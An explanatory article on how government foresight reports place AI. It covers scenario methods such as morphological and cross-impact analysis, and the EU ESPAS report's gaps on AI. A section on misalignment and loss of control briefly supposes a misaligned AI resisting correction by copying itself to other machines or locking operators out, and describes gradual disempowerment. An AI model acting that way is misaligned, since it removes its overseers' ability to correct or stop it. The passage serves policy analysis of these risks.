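# Artificial intelligence in government reports on long-term global trends

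## What is a government foresight report, and what does it mean to call AI a megatrend?

A government foresight report is a public document in which officials describe the forces they expect to shape the world over the next 5 to 30 years, and several ways the future could unfold. These reports usually cover population ageing, climate change, rivalry between great powers and new technology. The genre is well established. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) is the seventh in a series that began in 2003, and the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a foresight network of nine EU institutions and bodies, has published four reports since 2012. Foresight reports now also cover artificial intelligence (AI), and some public bodies have begun to write reports solely about it.

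Government foresight reports are based on strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions today, without claiming to predict which will happen. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) describes the aim as awareness of a changing context. The Ministry of Defence has a more practical concern, that without foresight, planners will assume a future that fits what they already believe.

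Suppose a town council has to decide whether to build a new primary school. The building will stand for fifty years, so the council needs some view of how the town might change. A forecast would give the probability of a particular outcome, such as a 70% chance that fewer than 300 children will need places in 2040. A risk register would rank possible problems, such as a flood or a failed boiler, by likelihood and damage. A strategy would commit the council to a plan, with a budget and a start date for construction. A foresight report would instead describe three or four different ways the town might look in 2040, and the councillors would judge for themselves whether the school makes sense in each.

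Most forecasting models become less reliable over longer periods, according to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) from the UK's Government Office for Science, because they project past trends forward and assume a fixed system, while the system itself changes. For example, a council's model fitted to twenty years of birth records will work well until the town's largest employer closes. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the same office, goes further and separates risk from uncertainty, which it defines as ignorance that no extra data or calculation of probabilities will remove. It therefore treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. As a result, a minister who reads its five scenarios cannot tell from them which one deserves most of the budget.

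In practice, foresight overlaps with forecasting. The Ministry of Defence starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible, then writes that the global balance of power "will almost certainly change". A claim that a trend will continue is a forecast, even without a number attached. Foresight teams seem to make loose predictions about their trends but decline to make any about their scenarios. Foresight also overlaps with risk registers, since the Ministry reports that earlier editions of its work informed the UK's National Risk Assessment.

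### The vocabulary

A trend is a change that began in the past, is happening now and has enough momentum to continue, such as the fifteen-year fall in births in the school's town. A megatrend is a large, slow change already under way that foresight teams expect to shape many areas of life for decades. The standard example is population ageing, which in the town will affect the buses, the clinic and the tax base as well as the school. *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* (Rostami-Tabar and Madden, 2026), a Cardiff University synthesis of ten trend reports, credits John Naisbitt's 1982 book *Megatrends* with making the word popular.

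A driver of change is a force that causes several trends at once. In the town it might be the price of housing, which pushes young families out, lowers the number of births and lengthens commutes. The Ministry of Defence uses the word in roughly this way, connecting six drivers to 22 underlying trends. Other organisations use it more loosely. The Government Office for Science calls any trend a driver once it affects the policy in question, and the *Foresight Dictionary* from Eionet, a European network of environmental bodies, counts trends, megatrends and wild cards all as examples of drivers. So one team can call AI a "driver" and another can call it a "trend" without disagreeing about AI itself.

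A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the future being studied and whose outcome is unknown. For the council, it is whether a battery company will build a factory on the land it has bought outside town. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, which planners use to test plans, not as a forecast. In one scenario, the factory opens and the school needs two classes for every year group. In another, the factory is never built and half the classrooms are empty. A scenario in which families move to town to work at a factory that never opens would be inconsistent. Planners stress-test the building plan by checking how it would perform in each scenario. They might find that a smaller school with room to extend would do tolerably well in both.

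Foresight teams usually list wild cards, which are unlikely events that would have a very large effect, separately from the main trends. One example would be a fire that destroys the only other primary school in the district. The Government Office for Science calls these events "shocks" and also includes policies that everyone expects to work but that fail.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. In the town, a clerk does it by collecting planning applications and monitoring the nursery's waiting list. UN Global Pulse's *Glossary* (2023) describes it as structured evidence-gathering, and the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) adds that it should look beyond the current parliamentary term. Foresight teams also have formal methods for combining what they find, including cross-impact analysis, in which they assess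 how a change in one factor would alter another, and morphological analysis, in which they list combinations of outcomes and remove those that contradict themselves.

### General reports and AI reports

Most foresight reports are general trend reports, which cover the whole strategic environment and treat AI as one subject among many. The full version of *Global Strategic Trends* runs to 456 pages in the Ministry of Defence's edition and covers nine world regions as well as the oceans, space and cyberspace. An AI-specific scenario report is about the future of AI itself. The Government Office for Science built *AI Scenarios 2030* on six critical uncertainties about AI: how capable it becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how it affects jobs, and how far nations cooperate over it. None is specifically about ageing or climate change. A reader who wants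 to know how AI will affect an ageing society therefore needs both kinds of report, because the general ones cover ageing but most of the material on AI is in the AI-specific ones.

The two kinds also go out of date at different speeds. ESPAS delivers its report ahead of each EU political cycle, so *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) had to stay useful for about five years. The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and had entirely rewritten them by June 2026.

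The table lists the main exercises. Rostami-Tabar and Madden draw on both the American entry, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, and the Singaporean one, the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces 2040* cards. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, published its entry, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, in 2024. The horizon listed for it comes from *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, a trade-press article by PPC Land. Canada and several other governments run similar exercises.

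| Exercise | Publisher | Edition | Looks ahead to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends to 2040* | ESPAS (EU) | Fourth, April 2024 | 2040 | General |
| *Global Strategic Trends* | Ministry of Defence (UK) | Seventh, September 2024 | 2055 | General |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science (UK) | Second set, June 2026 | 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 | AI-specific |
| *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* | OECD | November 2024 | 2040 | AI-specific |
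| *Global Trends 2040* | National Intelligence Council (US) | 2021 | 2040 | General |
| *Driving Forces 2040* | Centre for Strategic Futures (Singapore) | 2022 | 2040 | General |

The OECD report is part of a longer programme, *AI Futures*, which the organisation's AI policy observatory and foresight unit run with an expert group.

### Three places for AI

To call AI a megatrend is to claim that it has momentum, will last for decades and will affect most of what people do. The term also implies slow change, which fits AI badly. Rostami-Tabar and Madden quote a definition by Saritas on which megatrends are "slow to form", yet they include "AI-Enabled Transformation" in their list of 25 and cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as an example of unprecedented speed. AI is also harder to project than ageing, which qualifies as a megatrend because the pensioners of 2055 are already alive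 and have been counted, while nobody can yet count the AI systems that will exist then.

The Government Office for Science treats the pace of AI progress as a critical uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite of a megatrend. Both labels can be right if they apply to different things. The claim that AI will spread further is about as safe as trend claims get. It is still uncertain how capable AI will become, who will own it and whether it will stay under control, and calling AI a "megatrend" can make the answers to those questions seem as certain as its spread.

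A report's authors can put AI in one of three places, or in several at once.

A report can make AI a trend of its own, as Rostami-Tabar and Madden do. This makes AI easy to follow from one edition to the next and easy to assign to a particular ministry, but it makes AI's effects in other areas harder to see. On the Cardiff list, "Automation and the Transformation of Work" and "Cyber Weaponisation" are separate entries, so a reader has to combine them to learn how much change AI is expected to bring in total.

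Reports can instead list AI under technology. The Ministry of Defence does so in its driver "Technological advances and connectivity", where AI comes last in a list that opens with sensors, data, storage and processing power. The same document also includes AI in one of its 22 trends, on automation and dependence on AI. Grouping AI with other technologies shows what it needs from them, above all data and processing power, and guards against treating one invention as the whole of the future. But it hides what is distinctive about AI. An AI system can pursue goals, which storage does not do, so a paragraph that has to be true of both can include little about that.

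Alternatively, a report can treat AI as a force that changes every other trend. This helps show knock-on effects, such as what automation does for a country short of workers or what data centres do to electricity demand. But such a report tends to assume AI rather than examine it. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office's scenarios for its own use, it took highly capable AI as given and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. It kept three of the five scenarios and left out the two in which AI progress slows. This is a sensible way to study what advanced AI would do to hospitals, but it cannot show what happens to a hospital plan that depends on advanced AI if the AI comes late.

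### Misalignment and loss of control

Two further terms come from AI safety research, and reports do not always explain them. The glossary of *AI Scenarios 2030* omits both, though it has entries for "hallucination" and "jailbreak".

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its operators did not intend. For example, a council might tell an AI system to cut the cost of school buses, and the system might drop the stops at outlying farms because nobody told it that every child has to get to school. This is a mild case because a parent can complain and a clerk can restore the stops. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems, as when the clerk in this example cannot restore the stops.

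It can come suddenly. A capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction, for instance by copying itself to other machines or locking its operators out of their accounts. Within hours or days, people would find that their instructions no longer worked.

It can also happen gradually. The council lets the system plan the buses, then the admissions, then the budget, each time because it does the work better and more cheaply than the staff. Ten years later, the people who could have checked its plans have retired. Councillors still vote, but on proposals they can neither assess nor replace. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, in which human influence shrinks as more work and decisions pass to AI systems. This can happen without misalignment at any step, because every system might do exactly what its operators asked.

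The Government Office for Science lists AI systems operating outside human control and human dependence on AI as separate risks, which roughly match the two forms. The forms suit different parts of a foresight report. A sudden loss of control fits as a wild card, or as one scenario among several. The gradual form looks more like a trend, since it begins in the present and has signs that could be measured. In a general trend report, though, those signs may be scattered across the chapters on work, government and public trust, with no single chapter that brings them together.

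### "Not a statement of policy"

Nearly every report carries a disclaimer. The Government Office for Science prints "This is not a statement of government policy" on the pages of *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Ministry of Defence states that its findings do not represent the official policy of the ministry or the government. In the sixth edition, it added that they did represent the view of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the unit that wrote them. Noonan and colleagues write that their text binds none of the EU institutions that took part.

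The disclaimer lets officials describe the decline of an ally, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control, without their minister having to defend the passage in parliament. It also means that quoting such a passage as the view of the British government or the EU would be wrong.

The reports do influence policy. An older edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, which looked out to 2040, informed a defence green paper (a government consultation document), although the Ministry of Defence noted at the time that its findings were not necessarily an official position. The Government Office for Science writes that departments across government have used its first AI scenarios to stress-test policies. This influence is hard to trace because it comes through the assumptions that officials carry into later documents.

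*AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against its scenarios. The harms in them are what might follow if ministers took no action on AI before 2030, and the report notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

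## How do foresight teams turn interacting trends into scenarios?

A foresight team starts with far more material than a set of scenarios can hold. The Government Office for Science estimates that ten people who each write up one sign of change a week will have about sixty after six weeks. The team has to reduce this material to a few factors, decide how those factors combine, and describe the results as futures that a reader can imagine living in. Techniques for doing this differ considerably in how much weight they give to the effects of one trend on another.

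Teams that want outside opinion on what matters often use Delphi, a survey in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questions anonymously. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) gave an early account of it at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation. In the version the Government Office for Science recommends, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten issues. The organisers merge similar answers and send the list back, and each expert picks the ten most important. The organisers keep roughly the 40% picked most often and ask the panel to score those out of ten. The process ideally takes three to six months.

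This kind of Delphi survey produces a ranked list of issues and a record of where the panel disagreed. The organisers use judgement when they choose the panel, merge similar answers and interpret the averages. If half the panel gives an issue ten and the other half gives it two, its average is six, the same as for an issue that everyone finds moderately important, though the split is probably the more interesting finding. The Office advises teams to look beyond the highest-scoring issues, because a low score may point to a future controversy. The survey also rates each issue separately, so it doesn't show how one affects another.

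### From a long list to two axes

The team next sorts its trends by importance and certainty. Important trends with a fairly certain outcome, such as ageing, require action now. The team builds its scenarios from the critical uncertainties, which are the important trends whose outcomes are uncertain.

The classic way to turn trends into scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. The team takes ten or more critical uncertainties, describes two extreme outcomes for each, and groups the uncertainties into two bundles. Each bundle becomes an axis, and each of the four quadrants becomes a scenario. A workshop of 8 to 12 people can do this in four or five hours. When the Government Office for Science studied how British society might change by 2050 on the way to net zero emissions, one axis ran from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other from low to high growth and technological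 progress. The team named its four scenarios Atomised Society, Metropolitan Society, Self-Preservation Society and Slow Lane Society.

Four scenarios on a square are easy to explain to a minister, but combining trends on one axis excludes some possible futures. The net zero team put economic growth and technological progress on the same axis, so none of its scenarios describes a country where technology advances quickly while the economy stagnates. The Office also advises teams to choose independent axes so that the scenarios contrast. This is sensible advice for filling four quadrants, but it means that teams choose their two main uncertainties partly because they do not interact. Writers then have to add any interaction when they turn the quadrants into stories.

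### Judging combinations in pairs

General morphological analysis includes more uncertainties. The team starts with every combination of their outcomes and removes those containing two outcomes that cannot coexist. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that this is manageable because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations as uncertainties are added. Nine uncertainties with four outcomes each produce 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of outcomes to judge, and ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it.

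In an invented example, an energy ministry wants scenarios for 2040 and picks three uncertainties: whether AI capability advances fast or slowly, whether governments agree on shared rules for AI or become rivals, and whether electricity is ample or scarce. These give eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). The three uncertainties form three pairs, each with four pairs of outcomes, so the team has 12 judgements to make. It gives each pair of outcomes one of Ritchey's three grades: the two can fit together, are possible together but strained, or cannot coexist.

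| Pair of outcomes | Verdict | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, shared rules | Strained | Governments have little time to agree |
| Fast AI, rivalry | Fits | Each side hurries to stay ahead |
| Slow AI, shared rules | Fits | Negotiators have time |
| Slow AI, rivalry | Fits | Governments can fall out over other things |
| Fast AI, ample power | Fits | Data centres get what they need |
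| Fast AI, scarce power | Cannot coexist | Data centres could not run |
| Slow AI, ample power | Fits | Demand stays modest |
| Slow AI, scarce power | Fits | Shortage holds AI back |
| Shared rules, ample power | Fits | Countries have less to fight over |
| Shared rules, scarce power | Cannot coexist | Each government looks after itself |
| Rivalry, ample power | Fits | Countries can build supply at home |
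| Rivalry, scarce power | Fits | Countries compete for fuel |

The next table applies these verdicts to the eight combinations. Its last column shows what happens when the team changes one of them.

| | AI | Governments | Power | First result | After one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Shared rules | Ample | Survives | Survives |
| 2 | Fast | Shared rules | Scarce | Out | Out |
| 3 | Fast | Rivalry | Ample | Survives | Survives |
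| 4 | Fast | Rivalry | Scarce | Out | **Survives** |
| 5 | Slow | Shared rules | Ample | Survives | Survives |
| 6 | Slow | Shared rules | Scarce | Out | Out |
| 7 | Slow | Rivalry | Ample | Survives | Survives |
| 8 | Slow | Rivalry | Scarce | Survives | Survives |

Five of the eight combinations survive at first. Then an engineer on the team objects to the table entry that says fast AI and scarce power cannot coexist. She points out that a government could give data centres priority for electricity and let households go short. That one entry had ruled out combination 4 (fast AI, rivalry and a power shortage), which is arguably the future an energy ministry most needs to plan for. The team changes the entry to "strained" and restores the combination.

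The team still excludes combination 2 because it believes that shared rules cannot survive a shortage. That judgment also looks doubtful, since oil-importing countries responded to the 1973 oil shock by founding the International Energy Agency to deal with shortages together. If the team relaxes this judgment as well, all eight combinations survive. Ritchey reports that this often happens in models of the distant future, because few developments can safely be ruled out over decades. Most morphological models keep only 1% to 10% of their combinations.

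The reason for striking out a combination matters as much as the number of strikes. Ritchey distinguishes between logical contradictions, claims about how the world works, and views about what ought to happen. In a Swedish model of bomb-shelter policy, building "only in the largest cities" contradicts "the same shelter quality for everyone" whatever the facts are. The ministry's two strikes are claims about the world and could be wrong. In another of Ritchey's projects, fire chiefs struck out supplying specialised equipment to crews without proper training because they considered it bad practice. Teams can reasonably reject a policy on those grounds, but bad practice is a poor reason to reject a scenario because it could still happen.

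Ritchey also tells teams to strike a pair only where one factor constrains the other directly. If a power shortage damaged cooperation only through its effect on AI, the table would already contain that constraint. Striking the pair of power shortage and cooperation as well would count it twice and might remove possible futures.

Each surviving combination of trends, such as "slow AI, rivalry, ample power", is only a line in a table. To turn it into a scenario, someone has to decide who lives in that world and how it came about. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field's techniques, found that most of them produce the logic of a scenario but offer little help with writing the story.

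### What it means to say that trends interact

The ministry's table shows which outcomes can coexist, but not which outcomes cause others. Ritchey states that these judgments have no causal direction, although a team may use causal arguments to reach them. A reader cannot tell from the table whether an electricity shortage slows AI or AI's demand for electricity causes the shortage.

Foresight reports vary in how strong a claim they make about interactions between trends. The weakest claim is that AI, energy and geopolitics are interconnected, which is almost certainly true, but it is hard to imagine an event that would disprove it. A team makes a stronger claim when it draws the links, for instance with an arrow from electricity supply to AI capability but none from AI capability to the birth rate. A critic can then point to a missing arrow. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends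 starting scenario work with a map of the main variables and their relationships, sometimes in the form of a causal loop diagram. The strongest claim gives each link a sign or a size. A team might write that more electricity speeds up AI, or that a treaty would raise the chance of a trade deal from 50% to 75%. Policymakers can use such a claim to decide which direction to push a variable, and evidence can count against it.

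Positive and negative signs matter because of feedback loops, which are chains of cause and effect that lead back to their starting point. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more of the same change. For example, rivalry leads governments to speed up AI development, which deepens the rivalry. A balancing loop counteracts the original change. Ample electricity speeds up AI development, for instance, but new data centres then use up the electricity and development slows again.

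A list of trends with a paragraph on "interconnections" cannot show either kind of feedback loop. It gives AI and energy a page each and says that they affect each other, but readers need the direction and sign of both links to know whether changes in the two will keep growing or stabilise. Where several loops have opposing effects, readers also need to know which is strongest. In the futures wheel, another exercise from the Government Office for Science's toolkit, a team writes one change in the middle of a page and its consequences in rings around it. All the arrows point outwards, so the wheel cannot show a consequence affecting the original change.

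### Putting numbers on the links

Cross-impact analysis was the first of these methods to assign a number to every link a team considers. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first applied it in a game that Kaiser Aluminum used as a promotional gift. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others.

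In cross-impact analysis, experts choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability of each. They then estimate how probable each event would become if each of the others happened. Ten events require 90 of these estimates, and forty require 1,560. A computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it occurs, adjusts the odds of the others, and repeats this until every event has been decided. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event occurred becomes its new probability. In one of Gordon's examples, an event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if another event happens. This changes its odds from 1:3 to 3:2, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever the other event occurs.

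The arithmetic can also reveal contradictions in an expert's estimates. Suppose an expert gives one event a 50% chance and another a 60% chance. In 100 imagined futures, the events happen 50 and 60 times, so they must coincide in at least 10 and at most 50. If the more likely event happens, the chance of the other must therefore be between 10 in 60 (17%) and 50 in 60 (83%). An expert who answers 5% has to revise at least one estimate, and Gordon considers this kind of learning a major benefit of the exercise. The check works only if the experts had all the events in mind when they made their first estimates. Gordon acknowledges that the best way to ask for conditional probabilities was still an open question.

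Many experts would hesitate to give precise probabilities. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, does not use them. As the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, explains in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts score how strongly each outcome promotes or inhibits every other, then look for stable futures. The scores can come from published research, experts or the analysts' own estimates. ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre that developed the method, recommends it in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work out mentally.

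The energy ministry could score its three uncertainties like this:

| Cause | Effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity | Faster AI | 2 |
| More electricity | More cooperation | 2 |
| More cooperation | More electricity, through trade in fuel and power | 2 |
| More cooperation | Slower AI, through agreed limits | 1 |
| Faster AI | Less cooperation | 1 |
| Faster AI | Less electricity to spare | 1 |

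Each link also works in reverse, so scarce power slows AI as strongly as ample power speeds it up. A future is stable if the combined push on each factor favours the outcome it already has. For example, the combination of fast AI, rivalry and ample power passed the pairwise test, but the rivalry would not last, because ample power pushes governments towards shared rules with a strength of 2 and fast AI pushes them towards rivalry with a strength of only 1. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives two stable futures: fast AI with shared rules and ample power, and slow AI with rivalry and scarce power. The other four combinations left after the pairwise test, including the one the engineer restored, could exist for a while but would not last.

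Now suppose that AI uses far more electricity than the team assumed, and the last score in the table rises from 1 to 3. No stable future remains. Fast AI drains the electricity supply, and the shortage slows AI and worsens relations between governments. The supply then recovers, AI speeds up, relations improve, and the cycle repeats. A scenario that describes a single moment in 2040 would show only one point in this cycle. *Stability of cross impact matrices* reports a related problem: when analysts use an impact matrix to rank variables, the ranking can change significantly, and a stable state does not always exist.

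### Objections and replies

Every verdict and score in these examples was somebody's judgement, and a different team would have produced different futures. Lauer, de Castro and Carpintero (2024) write that scenarios "are not neutral objects derived from a purely scientific process". Practitioners mostly accept this and try to include a wider range of views or make the reasoning visible. The Government Office for Science recommends groups with varied backgrounds. Ritchey insists on an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and on a written reason for any verdict that is not obvious. A written reason does not make a verdict right, but the engineer at the ministry could challenge the entry on data centres only because she could see the reason for it.

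Another complaint is that scenarios come without probabilities, although Gordon's method does produce them if a team supplies the inputs. *Which biodiversity futures* (Lazurko 2026) gives the usual reply, that scenarios exist to characterise uncertainty. That is fair up to a point. But teams that decline to estimate how likely their scenarios are still make a very confident estimate when they strike out a combination as impossible, because they are in effect giving it a probability of zero.

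The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, explained which futures it excluded when it built the scenarios for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations, and then ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers. It excluded some as implausible. For example, it did not believe that the United States and China would enter an AI arms race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. It excluded others because they were less useful. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

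One exclusion may remove more than the Centre intended. Unless there is an international agreement on AI safety, it rules out scenarios in which one developer leads all others by a year and the United States leads China by less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but they are compatible if it is Chinese, at least on a literal reading of the definitions. The nine questions offer no other way to represent a scenario in which China is a year ahead.

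The four exclusions that the Centre explains would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre then reduced what remained to roughly ten scenarios by grouping similar futures and discussing which ones policymakers most needed. These steps narrowed the set proportionally more than the consistency check did. The Government Office for Science likewise had experts vote on which five of 13 consistent combinations to keep for its first AI scenarios. Ritchey says a team can flag doubtful pairs instead of striking them out, for instance as wild cards that new technology might make possible, and leave them in the model for later teams.

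Establishing whether any of this improves decisions is much harder. The Government Office for Science concedes that proving a project's impact afterwards "will be hard", partly because the benefit is often that nobody pursued a bad idea. In its view, impact comes from involving decision-makers in the work instead of handing them a finished report. That is plausible, but the case studies in its toolkit mostly describe how organisations used foresight, without a comparison group. The Food Standards Agency, for example, invited 300 people to a Delphi exercise on the UK food system and used the results to focus its research for the next two years, but this doesn't show whether it chose better research than it would have chosen anyway.

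A fair test of scenarios would give similar teams the same decision but provide scenarios to only some of them. Within days, researchers could measure whether the teams with scenarios considered more options or made less confident guesses. To find out whether those teams made better decisions, researchers would have to wait until the end of the period the scenarios cover, and even then they would see how the decisions fared in only one future.

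## Where do the European Union's trend reports place AI?

The EU's main trend report, *Global Trends to 2040* from ESPAS, treats AI mainly as one technology among several and gives it a few sentences in other chapters. The report describes trends and names the uncertainties around them, but does not combine those uncertainties into scenarios. The European Commission, a member of ESPAS, also publishes its own foresight reports. In 2025 it gave AI a larger role and named misalignment as a risk.

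### How the ESPAS report is built

The nine members of ESPAS include the three institutions that make EU law (the Parliament, the Council and the Commission), the diplomatic service, the Court of Auditors and the European Investment Bank. Their officials work together informally. ESPAS published its fourth report in April 2024, two months before the European elections, for the incoming leaders.

Noonan and colleagues cover ten trends: geopolitics, economic growth, demography, the environment, energy, equality, technology, health, how people live and work, and democracy. Each chapter describes what they observe today, the key uncertainties up to 2040 and what these could mean for the EU. In the final chapter, they set out choices in five areas (geopolitics, the environment, economics, technology and social solidarity) as open questions for EU leaders to answer. On technology, they ask how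 EU rules can encourage innovation and bring economic benefits while protecting people from harm.

The report contains no full scenarios. The geopolitics chapter mentions how "these scenarios" will unfold without having described any, and an endnote cites a set that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in 2023. A few charts come from scenario work elsewhere. One, from the European Central Bank, compares how much energy firms might use in 2030 under an accelerated, a late and a delayed move away from fossil fuels. Another, from the UN's climate panel, shows greenhouse gas emissions under different policies. The report has no similar chart for AI, such as one showing how the European economy might look if AI advances quickly.

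### AI across the ten trends

The executive summary doesn't name AI, although it lists technology as one of the ten trends and mentions job losses and the need for new skills. The full text names AI in six of its ten chapters.

| Chapter | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|
| Geopolitics | AI will change how countries conduct diplomacy and war |
| Economic growth | AI will have far-reaching effects on education, and its economic impact goes well beyond jobs |
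| Demography | No mention |
| Environment | No mention |
| Energy | No mention |
| Equality | A box on the very rich: AI and biotechnology will make extreme inequality worse |
| Technology | Growth, the green transition, science, rivalry between powers, and the risk of AI "taking over" |
| Health | Machine learning can speed up diagnosis and the search for treatments (the term "AI" does not appear) |
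| Living and working | Jobs, teaching, and AI as a teammate |
| Democracy | Misuse of AI, which the drafters weigh against technology's benefits for public services and consultation |

The most serious gap is probably in the demography chapter, where ESPAS does not consider whether AI could do some of the work as the number of working-age people falls. ESPAS expects the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age by 2040 than in 2023. The number of older people for every 100 of working age could rise from 33 in 2022 to almost 50. ESPAS's main remedy is to bring more women and older people into work. It calculates that 17.3 million more women would join the workforce by 2040 if women's participation matched that of the three best-performing member states.

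The chapter on living and working cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in jobs highly exposed to AI. This suggests there may be too few jobs, while another chapter describes too few workers, and the report doesn't connect the two. The effects could partly cancel out, or a country could have unfilled posts in its care homes and unemployed accountants at the same time. Each case would need different policies.

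The same chapter contains a chart that projects job changes "driven by technological progress" to 2030. According to the note beside it, the projection assumes "no significant disruption by new technologies". The chart comes from a Commission study of 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Its assumption fits poorly with the report's technology chapter, which suggests that AI could cause such a disruption.

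The discussion of energy has a similar gap. Noonan and colleagues attribute the growth of world energy consumption, 1.4% a year since 2012, to economic and population growth. They estimate that the EU needs to invest €584 billion in its electricity grid between 2020 and 2030, but they do not mention data centres. They discuss electricity for computing only in the technology chapter, where they put the digital sector at 5–9% of global electricity use and give no share for AI. One paragraph earlier, they write that AI could drive the green transition, but they do not say whether this benefit would outweigh the extra electricity demand.

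These are failures to connect trends, although the report's drafters consider the connections important. *Choosing Europe's future* (Noonan, 2024), an article for the European Parliament's research service, gives two examples of how trends affect one another, neither of which includes AI. In the first, geopolitical conflict harms prosperity, which leaves less money for the climate transition and so for green technology. The second is a reinforcing loop in which breakthroughs in energy and materials speed up the green transition, which restores prosperity, eases tensions and encourages countries to cooperate on new technology.

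The technology chapter of the 2024 report lists geopolitical ambition among the forces that speed up new technology. The report also describes how AI could become a geopolitical tool, which pushes the major powers to secure their own technologies and materials. It makes these points within two pages but does not conclude that rivalry and AI development could keep accelerating each other.

Some of the most concrete material on AI is in boxes headed "On the horizon", which come from the network's horizon scanning. One describes AI as a teammate that coordinates work, shares knowledge and helps evaluate performance. It adds that people in early research found working with a human more motivating and meaningful. Another covers virtual worlds that AI generates on demand for training, education or healthcare, and raises the question of what will bind communities together when people no longer share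 one world. A third warns that the richest 1% will have access to powerful tools, such as genetic enhancement, that most people cannot afford.

### The biggest disruptor and the peer

Noonan and colleagues write that the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images, "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded" because of its potential impact on skills and education, the economy and the welfare state. If they date the EU's founding to 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty took effect, their claim means that AI could disrupt Europe more than the internet, the financial crisis or the pandemic did.

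ESPAS gives no evidence of its own for this claim. Its endnote cites *The Digital World towards 2040*, a 2023 publication by the European Internet Forum, a Brussels discussion forum on digital policy. The claim appears under "key uncertainties", in a paragraph about whether technology will bring more opportunities or more threats. It is therefore fair to quote it as a possibility that ESPAS took seriously, but not as an ESPAS forecast.

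If this possibility is serious, it should affect the choices at the end of the report, but it does so only in the part on technology. There the report describes recent advances such as AI as "disruptive, exponential and all-encompassing" and raises the questions of what to regulate, how, and who should do it. The part on the social contract covers wages, pensions and public services, so a disruption of the welfare state would belong there. That part discusses housing costs, ageing, migration and non-standard work, but does not mention AI.

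The technology chapter also suggests that generative AI "towards 2040 could be a peer in human collaboration", without an endnote or a definition of "peer". In the mild sense, a peer is a program that contributes to a shared task. The box on digital teammates mostly uses this sense, since its concerns are job satisfaction, privacy and ethics. In the stronger sense, a peer's judgement counts for as much as a colleague's. Suppose three officials and an AI system assess applications for a building grant together, and the system disagrees with the officials. Somebody has to decide whether the officials can overrule it, and who answers to the applicant if they do not, but the chapter discusses neither question.

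### One sentence on loss of control

In the technology chapter, Noonan and colleagues write: "An extreme risk is of AI 'taking over' and provoking real life catastrophes." This is the only sentence in the report about people losing control of AI systems, and the words "misalignment" and "superintelligence" do not appear.

Elsewhere, the passages closest to gradual disempowerment are about other problems. The report warns that malign actors could misuse new technology, and that private companies will own and control technologies on which whole societies depend. In both cases people remain in control, though perhaps the wrong people. The chapter on living and working comes closer, with a remark that technologies increasingly shape how people make decisions, but it then turns to mistrust and loneliness.

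The sentence gives no mechanism, so "taking over" could mean either a sudden or a gradual loss of control. It also gives no date, and it appears under the heading "What we observe today" in a report that looks ahead to 2040. The report doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is. It calls the possible downsides of technology "unquantified", and the paragraph cites a source for the digital sector's electricity use but none for AI taking over.

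They propose no response to the risk. They praise two EU laws on digital markets and services as evidence that Europe can act quickly, but do not mention the EU's AI Act, which the Parliament had approved the month before. An official could not stress-test a policy against a risk described this briefly. An electricity grid operator, for example, would need to know whether to prepare for a control system that does not shut down when told to or for a future in which staff cannot run the grid without one.

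The report states that it covers the most relevant aspects of each trend and does not aim for a complete analysis, and many subjects get one sentence. But brevity does not fully explain the gap, because the report treats nuclear fusion, which is also speculative, quite differently. In a few lines, it reports that most fusion companies in a survey expected a plant to supply the grid by 2035, and adds that scientists are more cautious. The same space would have been enough to give a sourced date and a differing view for AI.

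### The Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports

The Commission published its first Strategic Foresight Report in 2020 and has published one every year since except 2024. Unlike the ESPAS reports, they are formal communications from the Commission to the Parliament and the Council. They include recommendations, and a reader can quote them as the Commission's view.

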